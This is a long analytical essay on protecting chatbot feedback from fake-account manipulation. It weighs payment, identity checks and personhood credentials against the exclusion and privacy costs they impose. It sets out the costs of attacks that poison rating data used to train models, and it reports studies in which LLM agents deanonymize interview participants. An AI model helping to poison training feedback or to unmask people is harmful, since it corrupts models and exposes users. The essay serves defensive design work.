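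Many of these claims seem to refer to real payments. On Base, 669 records included a code identifying a specific blockchain payment. In 668 of these, the money went into a single shared account that holds customers' money until a job is finished. The researchers couldn't reliably tell which rated agent, if any, each payment was for. A reviewer might therefore have copied the details of someone else's payment, or paid an agent with the same owner and lost only the fees.

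The researchers also searched the Base ledger for payments that reviewers hadn't mentioned. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made a payment of the kind these agents accept, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. The researchers don't report whether these reviewers' feedback was more honest than the rest, so the study doesn't show how well a verified payment would work.

An AI company that sells its own subscriptions can verify payments in its billing records, though this is harder for gift codes or plans that it sells through phone companies. It can also see which accounts use the same card. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the total influence of accounts that share a source of funds. For a chat model, this could mean limiting the total influence of accounts that use the same card. An attacker would then need many cards as well as many payments, but family members who share a card would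 have to share one person's influence.

Xiong and colleagues also want the cost of influence to rise with the value at stake. On Base, the median cost of pushing an agent's score past a chosen threshold was about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent with identifiable income had received $0.70. On Ethereum, another blockchain, suspected fakes affected 81% of the rated agents that had a valid registration and offered a service, compared with 26% of all rated agents. This is consistent with attackers choosing targets worth the effort.

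One proposal is a deposit that reviewers lose if someone successfully disputes their feedback. For a chat model, a refundable deposit would cost honest users less than a subscription, although they would still need a way to pay and some money to spare. Disputes over a thumbs-up would also be hard to settle, because a thumbs-up may express only taste.

### Who can't pay

A price that barely slows a narrow attack can exclude many honest people. The table compares two monthly prices with GDP per person (a country's economic output divided by its population), using rounded World Bank figures for 2024. The last column gives the share of adults who had a credit card in 2021, from the World Bank's Global Findex survey.

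| Country | Monthly GDP per person | $20 as a share | $5 as a share | Adults with a credit card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $7,200 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 67% |
| Brazil | $860 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 40% |
| India | $225 | 8.9% | 2.2% | 5% |

GDP per person overstates what most people can spend, because it includes company profits and because high earners pull up the average. A typical Indian adult would therefore have to spend more than 9% of their income on a $20 plan. But people who use ChatGPT are probably better off than the average person in their country, so the price may exclude a smaller share of users than the table suggests.

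The credit card figures also overstate the problem, since many people without a credit card can pay with a debit card or straight from a bank account. OpenAI began accepting UPI, India's widely used instant bank payment system, when it launched its cheaper ChatGPT Go plan there in August 2025. These options don't help people without an account, who number about 1.3 billion, or roughly a fifth of the world's adults, according to the 2025 Global Findex.

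Other people can't subscribe because of where they live. OpenAI's list of supported countries has long left out mainland China and Russia. Even where a foreign service is available, a local card may not work. After Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in March 2022, cards from Russian banks stopped working with foreign merchants. Teenagers in any country may have no card of their own.

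Many other free users could afford a subscription but find that the free plan meets their needs. A developer can't tell from an account's payment status whether its owner can't pay or doesn't want to.

### Cheaper plans and free offers

A developer can include more people by charging less in poorer countries, as OpenAI does in India with ChatGPT Go. But if feedback from a $5 account gets the same weight as feedback from a $20 account, the narrow attack costs $125 to $500, no matter how much subscribers in other countries pay.

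The developer could require a local card or phone number for the cheaper plan. That would make each fake account more expensive for an attacker abroad, but it would do little against one who lives in the country or hires people there. It would also exclude some honest users, such as migrants who still use a card from their home country.

Free promotions make fake accounts even cheaper. In November 2025, OpenAI began offering people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go. If a developer gave paid accounts extra weight and counted promotional accounts as paid, an attacker could avoid the subscription cost for a year and would need only what sign-up required, such as a phone number and a payment method. If the developer left promotional accounts out of the extra weighting, it would also leave out the honest people who joined through the offer, including many who couldn't have paid.

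The developer could instead set the weight in proportion to what each account actually pays. Suppose a $20 subscription gets a weight of 4, a $5 subscription gets a weight of 1 and a promotional account gets nothing extra. A unit of weight then costs an attacker $5 on either paid plan. But a subscriber paying $5 in India has a quarter of the influence of one paying $20 in the United States, although the Indian price is about eight times as large a share of GDP per person. As long as prices differ between countries, payment alone can't both give subscribers equal influence and make each unit of weight cost an attacker the same amount.

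A waiting period is a milder measure. If the developer counts a user's ratings only after three months of payment, the narrow attack costs $375 to $1,500 on the $5 plan and $1,500 to $6,000 on the $20 plan. The delay also excludes honest people who subscribe only in the months when they can afford it.

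## What identity checks and proof of personhood establish, and who cannot pass them

A developer that doesn't want influence to depend on money can check who its users are instead. Most identity checks are free for the user and take a few minutes. A check may establish that a human is behind an account, that the account belongs to a particular named person, or that its owner hasn't enrolled before.

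To limit each person to one vote, a developer must check whether that person has already enrolled. Without that check, one person can open fifty accounts and pass a test for humans on each, or verify all fifty with the same passport. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), which proposes websites that admit only visitors with proof that a person is behind them, cites Meta's estimate that duplicate accounts make up about 10% of its monthly active users and false accounts about 4%. Real people run the duplicates, so a test for humans wouldn't remove them.

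*Unique* is ambiguous here. The review *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020) calls identities unique if no two people share one, and singular if no person can get a second. Passport numbers are unique but not singular, because someone with two nationalities can have two passports.

A service can also limit people to one account without knowing their names. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) separates identity from personhood and discusses pseudonym parties, where people gather in person at the same time and each leave with one anonymous token. Nobody can collect a second token because all the parties happen at once. This meets Douceur's condition that everyone take the test at the same moment, but few chatbot users would travel to a meeting just to rate responses.

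### What common credentials show

The table compares five credentials that a developer could accept.

| Credential | Is it a human? | Which person is it? | Has this person enrolled before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Weak evidence | Usually unknown to the developer | Weak evidence, because one person can have several numbers |
| Government document with a selfie | Yes, unless the images are fake | Yes | Only if the developer compares documents across accounts |
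| World ID (iris scan) | Yes, at enrolment | No | Yes, among World's own users |
| EU digital wallet | Yes | Yes, if the user shares their name | Not yet |
| Vouching by other people | Usually | Not necessarily | Weak evidence |

The social network X requires a unique phone number from each contributor to Community Notes, which add context to posts, partly to stop fake accounts from skewing the notes' ratings. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personhood credentials* that attackers can pass the text-message check with virtual numbers. They also cite a very uncertain estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year in 2022.

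A government document is harder to get in quantity, but a photo of one is easy to fake. Adler and colleagues warn that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driver's licence, and that attackers can buy photos of real people holding their passports. Many passports and some national ID cards contain a chip with digitally signed data, and reading the chip is much safer than trusting a photo of the document.

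Vouching requires no documents. A new user gets a credential when enough existing users confirm that they know the person, but someone with separate circles of friends may be able to get a credential from each. Vouching also excludes people who don't know anyone in the system. One user of BrightID, an app that works this way, complained in a review that it was hard to find people to connect with.

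### Anthropic's identity check

Anthropic asks some Claude users to prove their identity. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, users may see the request when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. The company doesn't specify which capabilities, or how it picks accounts during routine checks.

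Anthropic's identity check requires a physical, government-issued photo ID and a phone with a camera, and may also require a live selfie. Anthropic accepts passports, driver's licences, state or provincial ID cards and national identity cards from most countries. It refuses expired documents, scans, screenshots, photocopies, digital IDs such as mobile driver's licences, temporary paper IDs, student cards, employee badges and bank cards. A user who fails can try again, use another document or contact the company.

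A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic sets the rules for how Persona uses them and how long it keeps them, and can look at the records when needed, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic's stated purposes are to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and meet legal obligations. It doesn't train models on the identity data. The page doesn't cover feedback, and using the result of an identity check to weight ratings would go beyond those purposes.

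The check establishes that a human with a particular name is behind the account. The page doesn't mention limiting accounts per person or comparing a new document with those from other accounts. A developer using a check like this to enforce one vote per person would have to add that comparison, and so keep some record of every document it accepted.

Verification can also put an account at risk. An earlier version of Anthropic's page listed use by under-18s and sign-ups from unsupported locations among the reasons for a ban after verification. People in those groups have good reason not to start the process. The current version gives only violations of the usage policy and terms of service as examples.

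### World ID

World ID comes closer to establishing that a person hasn't enrolled before. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded the project behind it, World, which launched as Worldcoin in 2023. To enrol, a person looks into an Orb, a ball-shaped device that turns the pattern of their irises into a code. World compares the code with those of everyone already enrolled and issues a credential if it finds no match. The person doesn't have to give a name.

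This comparison has to be extremely accurate because the system checks each newcomer against everyone already enrolled. With 18 million people enrolled, it can confuse two people no more than once in 18 billion comparisons if it is to wrongly reject at most one honest newcomer in a thousand.

An executive at Tools for Humanity, which develops World ID, gave the figure of 18 million in Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it*. Even if all of these people used ChatGPT every week, they would make up only 1.5% of its weekly users, while individual subscribers make up about 7%. A developer that accepted only ratings backed by World ID would therefore exclude more people than one that accepted only subscribers' ratings.

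Whether people can enrol depends heavily on where they live. Biometric Update lists Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea as places that have banned World or taken regulatory action against it. Kenya suspended enrolment in August 2023, and Spain's data protection authority ordered a temporary stop in March 2024. Some governments have since lifted their restrictions. According to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*, Tools for Humanity plans to scale back in most markets and concentrate on the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Germany and South Korea are on both lists, so World doesn't always leave after regulatory action. But the new plan would make enrolment easier mainly in rich countries, where more people can also afford a subscription.

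World has also paid people in cryptocurrency for enrolling. Matt Moynahan, who runs the security company GetReal and is critical of World, gives the example of a 19-year-old in Nairobi who signs up for $40 in tokens. Brazil's data protection authority barred such payments in January 2025 because they could undermine free consent. The payments may also attract people who care more about the money than the credential and would be more willing to sell it.

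### The European digital wallet

EU law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. The wallet is a phone app that holds official data about its owner, and each person's set of data must be unique within the member state. Porcelli explains that the wallet can prove to a website that its owner has such data without revealing any of it. In a discussion paper, the European Commission considered this enough to show that a user is human, provided that a limit prevents people from reusing the proof.

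The wallets don't yet have that limit. They can give each website a pseudonym for the owner, but the current design lets the owner delete it and get another, so one person could return to the same developer as several people. The developer could instead recognise a returning user by the official data, but then it could also track the user between visits. Porcelli notes that even this would fail when wallets start showing each copy of the data only once.

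The EU has about 5% of the world's population, so a global chat model would need other credentials for most of its users. People with official data from two member states might also be able to enrol twice, because the law requires the data to be unique only within each state.

### Personhood credentials and their critics

Adler and colleagues propose a general standard for such systems. A personhood credential, as they define it, is a digital credential that lets people show online services that they are real without disclosing any personal information. It has to meet two requirements:

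- **A limit per person.** The issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential. Credentials also expire, or the issuer regularly checks that the original holder still has them, which reduces theft and transfer.
- **Unlinkable pseudonyms.** The holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service. Neither the services nor the issuer can connect these pseudonyms or trace what the person does, even if they work together.

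Each service can still recognise a credential that someone has already used there, so a developer could count one vote per credential without learning anyone's name. Adler and colleagues suggest that this could help when AI companies ask the public how their models should behave. Adler and Hitzig worked at OpenAI at the time, and the paper states that it doesn't endorse World ID or any other particular system.

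The limit applies to each issuer, not to the whole system. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, because a single one would have too much power over people and their data. But each extra issuer weakens the limit on votes. If issuer $i$ gives each person $k_i$ proofs in a given period, the number of votes $N$ that one person can cast is, in a formula from Porcelli:

$$N \le \sum_i k_i$$

Suppose a developer accepts credentials from three issuers, each of which gives one per person. One issuer checks passports, one scans irises and one relies on vouching. Someone with a passport, an Orb iris scanner nearby and friends in the vouching system gets three votes. A refugee with no documents may get one. The developer can't merge the three votes, because the credentials are designed so that nobody can link them. If the developer accepts only one issuer, it excludes everyone who can't meet that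 issuer's conditions.

Adler and colleagues also describe risks to access, free expression, the balance of power, and security. Frequent checks may put off people who are less comfortable with technology, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Issuers could create fraudulent credentials for their own benefit, and holders of genuine ones could lose or sell them. Adler and colleagues also warn that people may discount what someone without a credential writes, and a weighting scheme would deliberately discount that person's ratings.

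They expect less exclusion if a credential only unlocks optional parts of a service. With feedback weighting, people without a credential can still use the model, but they have to use whatever version the credential holders' ratings produce.

Porcelli's main criticism is that the proposal doesn't name the trusted issuer, although enrolling people is the hardest part of any such system. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) argues that people can't validly consent to proving that they are human if they have no workable way to opt out. It adds that almost no indicator is universal. Not everyone has an iris, for example, and an error in a biometric system may exclude someone permanently because people can't change their bodies.

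For *Personhood Credentials*, Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 potential users, mostly in the United States and Europe, in October 2024. For a chat model, participants most often preferred to prove their personhood with a phone number, followed by an iris scan. For banking, health care and government services, they preferred government ID. The interviewers had used an iris scan as their example for chat models, which may have made it seem a more natural choice. Participants were also unusually well educated (87% held a bachelor's degree), and 65% had a background in technology.

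One participant on the US West Coast thought travelling to an Orb was impractical, and said she would rather keep using email or other traditional methods because she knew what data they kept. If other users share her preference for email, the credential they like best for a chat model is also one of the easiest for an attacker to get in bulk.

### Selling, renting and lending credentials

A system can correctly verify that each member is a unique person and still let some people control others' votes. Idena, a blockchain project launched in August 2019, had all its members take a timed test simultaneously so that one person couldn't take many. The test asked them to pick out pictures that told a meaningful story. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reports that hidden pools of accounts soon formed anyway. Some were cooperatives, but most were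 controlled by "puppeteers", who at best paid the participants for periodically proving that they were unique. The project reached a crisis in May 2022 and changed its approach. Idena had only several thousand members at about that time, so the problem arose while it was still small.

*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) states that the guarantees of systems such as World ID hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share a credential and automated agents can't generate one.

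World addresses this by checking the holder's face again. Its Face Auth feature does so on the user's phone, according to *BioBind* (2026). A draft design would instead match the face in a protected part of a cloud server and tie the result to both the credential and the service's request. Participants in Ide and Sharma's study also suggested periodic biometric checks. Such checks make a credential harder to sell outright, because the buyer needs the original holder for each check, but they don't stop the holder from rating answers as someone else instructs.

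Porcelli concedes that his system can't distinguish a rented credential from one that a person has lent to their own AI assistant. It can only limit how many votes each person has to sell. If each person has one vote, anyone who sells it can no longer vote themselves. This is a weak deterrent for chat feedback, because most people rarely rate answers and some may sell their unused vote cheaply.

If people charge $5 each to help an attacker, a narrow attack under a per-person limit costs the same as hiring subscribers at that price. A broad campaign that needs 500,000 people costs no more than buying that many $5 subscriptions for a month. But under a payment rule, a single attacker with enough money can open all the accounts, while a per-person limit forces the attacker to recruit half a million people and hope that none of them reports it.

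### People who can't or won't enrol

More than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank, down from 850 million in 2021. They are about a tenth of the world's population but probably a smaller share of chat-model users. Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity* reports that many are children whose births nobody registered. Others may have no internet access.

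Online checks can exclude people who have identity documents. An earlier edition of the World Bank's *Global Dataset* counted at least 1.1 billion people with no digital record of their identity, and Biometric Update reports that digital ID systems are inaccessible to close to 3 billion. Anthropic's check avoids this problem by accepting physical documents, but it requires a camera phone and an undamaged, unexpired document.

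Some people with the right document still fail identity checks. In 2024, researchers working with the US General Services Administration published a test, with almost 4,000 participants, of five commercial products that match a selfie to an identity document. One product wrongly rejected about 10% of participants, with no clear difference between groups. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others. These results don't show how well Persona's product works, so a developer would need failure rates by group from its own supplier.

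Face matching can also confuse two different people. The US standards institute NIST reported in 2019 that many algorithms did this 10 to 100 times as often with Asian and African American faces as with white ones. This error lets an impostor through a selfie check. It would also shut out an honest newcomer in a check for earlier enrolment, by mistaking them for someone who already had a credential.

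Disability is another barrier, since photographing a document or taking a selfie usually involves lining up a camera by sight. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) examines how identity checks for government services affect blind and low-vision people. Its 13 interviews are too few to estimate how often these checks fail.

Far more people may be unwilling to enrol than unable to. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which two-thirds of Americans were uncomfortable uploading a government ID to a social media company to prove their age. Another survey that year, by the identity-checking company Jumio, found that 62% of Americans were open to using a digital ID for online verification. The questions differ, and Jumio has a commercial interest in the answer. Neither survey covered showing a document to make one's chatbot ratings count for more, which is a much smaller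 benefit than access to an account.

### How the skew differs from that of payment

Payment favours people with money, while a document check favours people who have government papers and are willing to show them, and these are often different people. A subscription is expensive relative to income in India, but almost all Indian adults have an Aadhaar number, which the government links to their fingerprints and irises. In the United States, a subscription is cheap relative to income, but many people don't want to upload an ID. Compared with payment, a document check could therefore give Indian users more influence and American users less, if the developer accepted the documents Indians have.

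In Jumio's survey, about 78% of people in Singapore were open to digital ID, compared with 71% in Mexico and 62% in the United States. If a model had equally many users in Singapore and the United States, and everyone open to digital ID enrolled, Singaporeans would have 56% of the votes instead of 50%. That distortion is much smaller than in the earlier example of a subscriber-only pool, which roughly halved India's share of influence. But the survey is a rough guide, because people often behave differently from what they tell a survey, and a national average hides which people refuse.

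A limit per person also treats enrolled users more equally than paid subscriptions do. A rich user can buy three subscriptions, but if a single issuer gives each person only one credential, every holder has one vote whatever their income. This equality excludes anyone who can't or won't enrol.

A developer could include more people by accepting either a payment or an identity check. Someone without a bank account could show a document, and someone unwilling to show one could pay. But an attacker could also choose whichever was cheaper, and an honest person with two accounts could pay for one and show a document for the other, so their feedback would count twice.

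## Privacy costs and the exclusion of anonymous users

A card payment or an identity check makes a rating easier to trace to a person. This matters more for chat models than for most products, because each rating comes with a conversation. Some people won't give up anonymity to make their ratings count for more. Others use the model without an account, so they have nothing to attach a credential to.

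### What each party learns

To weight a rating, a developer needs to know only whether the account has the right credential. In practice, the developer and its contractors usually collect much more information.

| Who holds the records | Paid account | Document check | Personhood credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The account, its payment history and the rated conversation | The account, the result of the check and the rated conversation, and sometimes access to the document | A pseudonym and the rated conversation |
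| Payment or identity company | The payer's name and card, and the fact that they pay the developer | The person's name, document and face, and the fact that the developer asked for them | Who enrolled, but not which services they use |
| Someone who obtains both sets of records | Which named person had which conversation | Which named person had which conversation | No link through the credential itself |

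The identity check for Claude fits the middle column, since the contractor Persona holds the images and Anthropic can view them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, the check also turns the selfie into a template of the person's facial geometry and compares it with the document. If this data leaks, the person can't replace their face as they could a card number.

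The last row of the table applies to courts as well as thieves. Anthropic promises not to share verification data beyond its fraud-prevention partners, except where valid legal process requires it. Courts can also demand users' conversations. In November 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to give the New York Times and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, as evidence in a copyright case.

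A developer can reduce the risk by separating ratings from accounts. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company unlinks a rated conversation from the user's ID and keeps it apart from the person's other conversations. Weighting makes this separation less complete because the weight stays with the conversation. A weight of 5, for example, shows that the user paid or passed a check. If the weight followed the price of the subscription, it would also hint at the user's country. A scheme with two levels therefore reveals less than one with twenty.

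### Why a rating reveals more than a vote

A rated conversation may contain details of the user's job, illness or marriage. Users may not realise how much they share by rating an answer, since OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Rating can also expose an employer's confidential material. According to the business version of Anthropic's training page, an employee who rates an answer may bring an otherwise excluded conversation into training. This is presumably one reason Anthropic lets an organisation's owners switch the rating buttons off.

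People disclose personal matters even when they know strangers will read them. *WildChat* (2024) is a public collection of more than a million conversations from a site that offered free access to ChatGPT without an account. Users had to agree twice to the release of their conversations, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), but *Trust No Bot* (2024) found "deeply personal self-disclosures" in them. The WildChat team had used software to remove names, email addresses and similar details, but missed some sensitive information and had to clean the data again after other researchers pointed this out.

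Removing names also protects people less than it used to, because language models can search the web for someone who fits the remaining details. Researchers tested this on 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details before making the interviews public in December 2025. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. They checked the matches by hand and judged that their program had identified nine scientists correctly, though they couldn't be certain. It named two others wrongly and gave no name for the rest.

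The same program did better on Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers took 338 users whose identities they knew from links to LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave the program a summary of what each user had written. It correctly named 226 of them and made 25 wrong guesses. These people hadn't tried to hide, so the program would probably identify a smaller share of ordinary users. Each search cost between $1 and $4. Searching for the users in a million rated conversations would therefore cost at least $1 million, but a stalker or a government could afford to search for a few.

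In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the test to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Those interviews were about people's work, so they probably contain more clues to identity than a typical chat. But even at a tenth of that rate, someone could trace about 3,400 conversations to the people who wrote them in a training set of a million, the size Meta used.

Wen and Li also wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so that they could check every answer. The best models named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases. All of these people had public web pages, so the figure is too high for the general population. Three models named 15% to 28% of them without searching the web.

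Masking names and other specific terms, a usual way of cleaning text, gave little protection. In a sample of interviews that at least one model had been able to trace, at least one could still trace 85% after masking. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better and halved the models' average accuracy. But a developer can't freely do this to rated conversations, because changing a user's illness or profession may turn a good answer into a bad one. Keeping only the last few messages would help less than one might expect, since more than half of the personal details in the interviews came after the first exchange.

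Without account records, a search like this produces a guess. Someone who also obtains the developer's payment or identity records can confirm it.

### Leaks of identity documents

In October 2025, the chat platform Discord announced that an intruder had broken into the systems of a customer-service contractor. The intruder wanted a ransom from Discord. In *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), Discord estimates that the intruder may have seen photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The intruder may also have obtained names, email addresses, IP addresses, the last four digits of payment cards and messages to support staff. According to the company, the breach did not involve passwords, full card numbers or users' other messages.

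The contractor had been using the ID photos to review appeals about users' ages, so a leak of this kind affects people who have had trouble with a check. If a face-matching product wrongly rejects some groups more often, more of their members will have to appeal and send further documents that could leak.

A much larger leak followed in 2026. On September 1, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a criminal service was selling scans of more than 153 million driver's licences from the United States and Canada. With passports and other documents, the total was over 170 million, according to Biometric Update's *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web*. The seller claimed to have been copying new records for more than a year. The identity-checking company IDScan confirmed that an intruder may have copied customers' data, but it didn't give a number (Smalley, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers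 offer 153 million driver's license scans*, 2026).

Those scans apparently came from cards handed over in person, for example to rent a car, so the case is weak evidence of how well companies protect online checks. It does show how many scans one contractor can accumulate. If OpenAI asked one in ten of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users for a document, its contractor would handle 120 million. Online checkers have also made mistakes. 404 Media reported in 2024 that AU10TIX, which checked documents for TikTok, Uber and X, had left an administrator's login details online for more than a year, potentially giving hackers access to users' licences.

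The simplest precaution is to delete the images quickly. When Discord briefly tested Persona's age check, it allowed users' information to be stored for up to seven days, according to Fortune (2026). But a developer that wants to stop one person from verifying fifty accounts has to keep some record of each document. If that record is just a scrambled nine-digit document number, a thief who knew the scrambling method could try all billion possible numbers in minutes. The developer can prevent this by mixing in a secret key and storing the key somewhere else.

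### How a credential can carry weight without a name

A developer can also avoid collecting identities. Cryptographers have developed ways for someone to prove that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one.

First, an issuer, such as a government office, checks that the person is eligible and hasn't already enrolled. The issuer knows who the person is, just as an election official knows who collects a ballot paper.

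The second step is to give the person a credential that they can show to the developer but that the issuer can't recognise later. One method is a blind signature, which David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s. It works like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto a sheet the signer never sees.

In the simplest version, the issuer publishes two numbers, $n$ and $e$, and keeps a third number, $d$, secret. The user's phone picks a random token $m$ and a random number $r$ to disguise it, and sends the issuer

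$$m' = m\,r^e \bmod n$$

where "mod $n$" means the remainder after dividing by $n$. The issuer signs this by raising it to the power $d$. The three numbers are chosen so that the powers $e$ and $d$ cancel out, so the result is $m^d\,r \bmod n$. The phone divides out $r$ and is left with the signature $s = m^d \bmod n$. Anyone can check the signature by confirming that $s^e \bmod n$ equals $m$.

For example, let $n=33$, $e=3$ and $d=7$. The user picks the token 5 and the disguise 2, calculates $5 \times 2^3 = 40$, and sends the issuer 7, the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer computes $7^7$ and returns its remainder, 28, which the phone divides by 2 to get 14. The developer receives the token 5 and the signature 14, and confirms that $14^3 = 2{,}744$ leaves a remainder of 5. The issuer saw only 7 and 28, so it can't recognise the token even if the developer shares its records. Real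 systems use numbers with more than 600 digits, too large to break by trial and error, and add protections against forged tokens.

The other method is a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing anything else. The user's phone stores a secret number that the issuer has certified. The phone can prove that it has a certified number without disclosing the number or the certificate.

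In the third step, the phone uses the secret to create a pseudonym for one developer and one round of training:

$$P = F_k(\text{developer}, \text{training period})$$

The function $F$ always gives the same result for the same inputs, but nobody can work out $k$ from the result. The phone sends $P$ with the rating, along with a proof that it calculated $P$ correctly. A person gets a different pseudonym in each period and at each company, and nobody without the secret can link these pseudonyms.

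Finally, the developer looks for $P$ in its list for the current period. If $P$ is already there, the person has already rated, and the developer doesn't count the new rating. To allow two ratings per period, the phone can add a counter to the formula, set to 1 or 2, and prove that the counter is within the limit. With blind signatures, the issuer instead gives each person a fixed number of tokens per period, and the developer keeps a list of the tokens it has received.

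Both methods depend on the issuer's check in the first step. Someone who enrols twice gets two secrets, and the developer can't tell that both belong to one person. Changing the pseudonym every period also prevents the developer from recognising people who broke its rules earlier, such as someone caught selling ratings the month before. Adler and colleagues propose a pseudonym that stays the same within each service, so that the service can keep such people out.

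### What the credential can't hide

The credential hides a user's identity only if nothing else reveals it, and the most obvious risk is the user's own account. The developer has the rated conversation in its logs, so if the user was signed in, it can match the text to the account. The credential still keeps the developer from seeing the user's passport and the issuer from learning that they use a chatbot. But the rating is anonymous to the developer only if the whole conversation takes place without an account.

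Even then, the conversation may reveal who wrote it, as the interview experiments show. No credential can fix this, because the developer can't learn from the rating without the text.

WildChat's publishers released a scrambled version of each user's IP address and only a rough location, and concluded that nobody could feasibly trace a conversation to an individual. *WildFeedback* (2024) notes that the scrambled addresses, combined with details of the user's browser and language settings, could let researchers link conversations from the same person. Linking them doesn't name the person, but several conversations contain more clues to someone's identity than one does.

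Credentials can also make people in small groups easier to identify. Suppose 2,000 people in a small country use the model and hold a credential from the national issuer. If each rates one answer every nine months, the group leaves about seven ratings a day. If someone with access to the feedback knew that a colleague in this group had rated an answer yesterday, they would have only about seven conversations to look through. The developer can make this harder by deleting the issuer's name and the exact time of the rating once it has checked the credential.

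### Whether login and real-name rules change the feedback

People may behave differently once they have to identify themselves, even if nobody ever misuses their data. Huang and colleagues, who recommended that Chatbot Arena require logins, warn that votes could shift when users no longer feel anonymous. They didn't measure this effect. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, was adding a login at the time, so they could have compared votes from before and after the change.

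Stronger evidence comes from wikis, websites that their readers write together. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2021) studied 136 wikis that suddenly began to require an account for editing. The rule led to a small increase in new accounts and stopped a large part of the vandalism and other poor edits. But most of the edits it stopped were good ones, including some from people who already had accounts. Rating an answer takes much less effort than editing an article, so people may be even less willing to create an account for it. But many chatbot users already have an account for other reasons, such as saving their conversations, and the rule would add no burden for them.

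From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify commenters' identities, although people could still post under a pseudonym. *Real Name Verification Law on the Internet* (Cho, 2011) found that participation fell at first but recovered in the long run, and that abusive comments became less common. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two Korean sites, Nate and Cyworld. The Constitutional Court struck down the law in 2012.

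The Korean comments were public, while only the developer sees a thumbs-down. Chatbot users therefore have less reason to fear embarrassment or retaliation from strangers, so some of the Korean effect may not carry over. But they may have more to hide, since they often ask a chatbot about things they wouldn't post. An identity check would most likely change which subjects people are willing to rate. Suppose a tenth of ratings concern health, debt or other sensitive subjects, and half of the users who give those ratings stop because of the check. The share of ratings on sensitive subjects would fall to about 5%, and the model would learn less about how to handle them.

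Participation may recover, as it did in South Korea, without the same people coming back. A developer that looks only at the total number of ratings could miss this.

### The case for excluding logged-out users

A developer has a good reason to ignore feedback from people without an account, because it can't easily tell whether one person is voting repeatedly. Users can delete cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a returning browser. Limits based on IP addresses are unreliable too, because an attacker can cheaply rent thousands of addresses, and all the students in a university may share a few.

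Accounts also let the developer examine a user's voting history. Huang and colleagues designed a test that calculates how likely an honest user would be to cast a given series of votes, and flags the account if the probability is below 1%. Suppose honest users choose a certain model 40% of the time when it appears. An honest user would choose it five times in a row about 1.02% of the time, which is just above the threshold. A sixth vote lowers the probability to 0.4%, and the test flags the account. A visitor who deletes their cookies after every vote never builds up such a history.

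In simulations, attackers easily avoided the test by copying the public ranking when they voted on models they didn't care about. The test would also be hard to apply to ordinary chat feedback, where each user rates different answers and few people rate more than once a month. Most honest accounts would have too short a history to show anything. An account is therefore useful mainly because it lets the developer limit how often its owner can rate.

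Outsiders know too little about logged-out users to estimate what is lost by excluding them. Chatterji and colleagues left them out of the message sample in OpenAI's usage study to keep the sample consistent over time, not to guard against fake votes. The sample began in May 2024, but the researchers' dataset contained logged-out users' messages only from March 2025. Without their messages, the study can't show whether logged-out users ask about different subjects or are less satisfied.

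WildChat is a poor substitute. *AI Fiction in the Wild* notes that nobody knows who its anonymous users were, and cites research showing that heavy users dominate it more than they do a random sample of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. The site's free access to GPT-4 probably attracted heavy users. Dropping the account requirement therefore doesn't guarantee a more typical group of users.

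### Four ways to treat logged-out feedback

A developer that lets logged-out visitors rate answers can treat their feedback in four ways.

| Treatment | What an attacker can still do | What honest logged-out users get |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude it | Open accounts instead | No influence |
| Give it a low weight | Send more ratings to make up for the low weight | A little influence, which an attack can drown out |
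| Use it only for evaluation | Try to sway decisions about which version to release | Indirect influence |
| Accept anonymous, rate-limited tokens | Buy or rent more devices or credentials | Full influence, if they can get tokens |

A low weight alone provides little protection, because an attacker can send almost any number of ratings without an account. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 ratings from accounts, each with a weight of 1, and 200 from honest logged-out users, each with a weight of 0.2. An attacker who adds 5,000 logged-out ratings gets 49% of the total weight. The developer can prevent this by fixing the combined weight of all logged-out ratings at 40, their total before the attack. The attacker's share then falls to less than 4%, but the honest logged-out users' share also falls, from 3.8% before the attack to 0.15%. The developer would also need a cap for each topic, since an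 attacker could otherwise concentrate all the logged-out weight on an obscure one.

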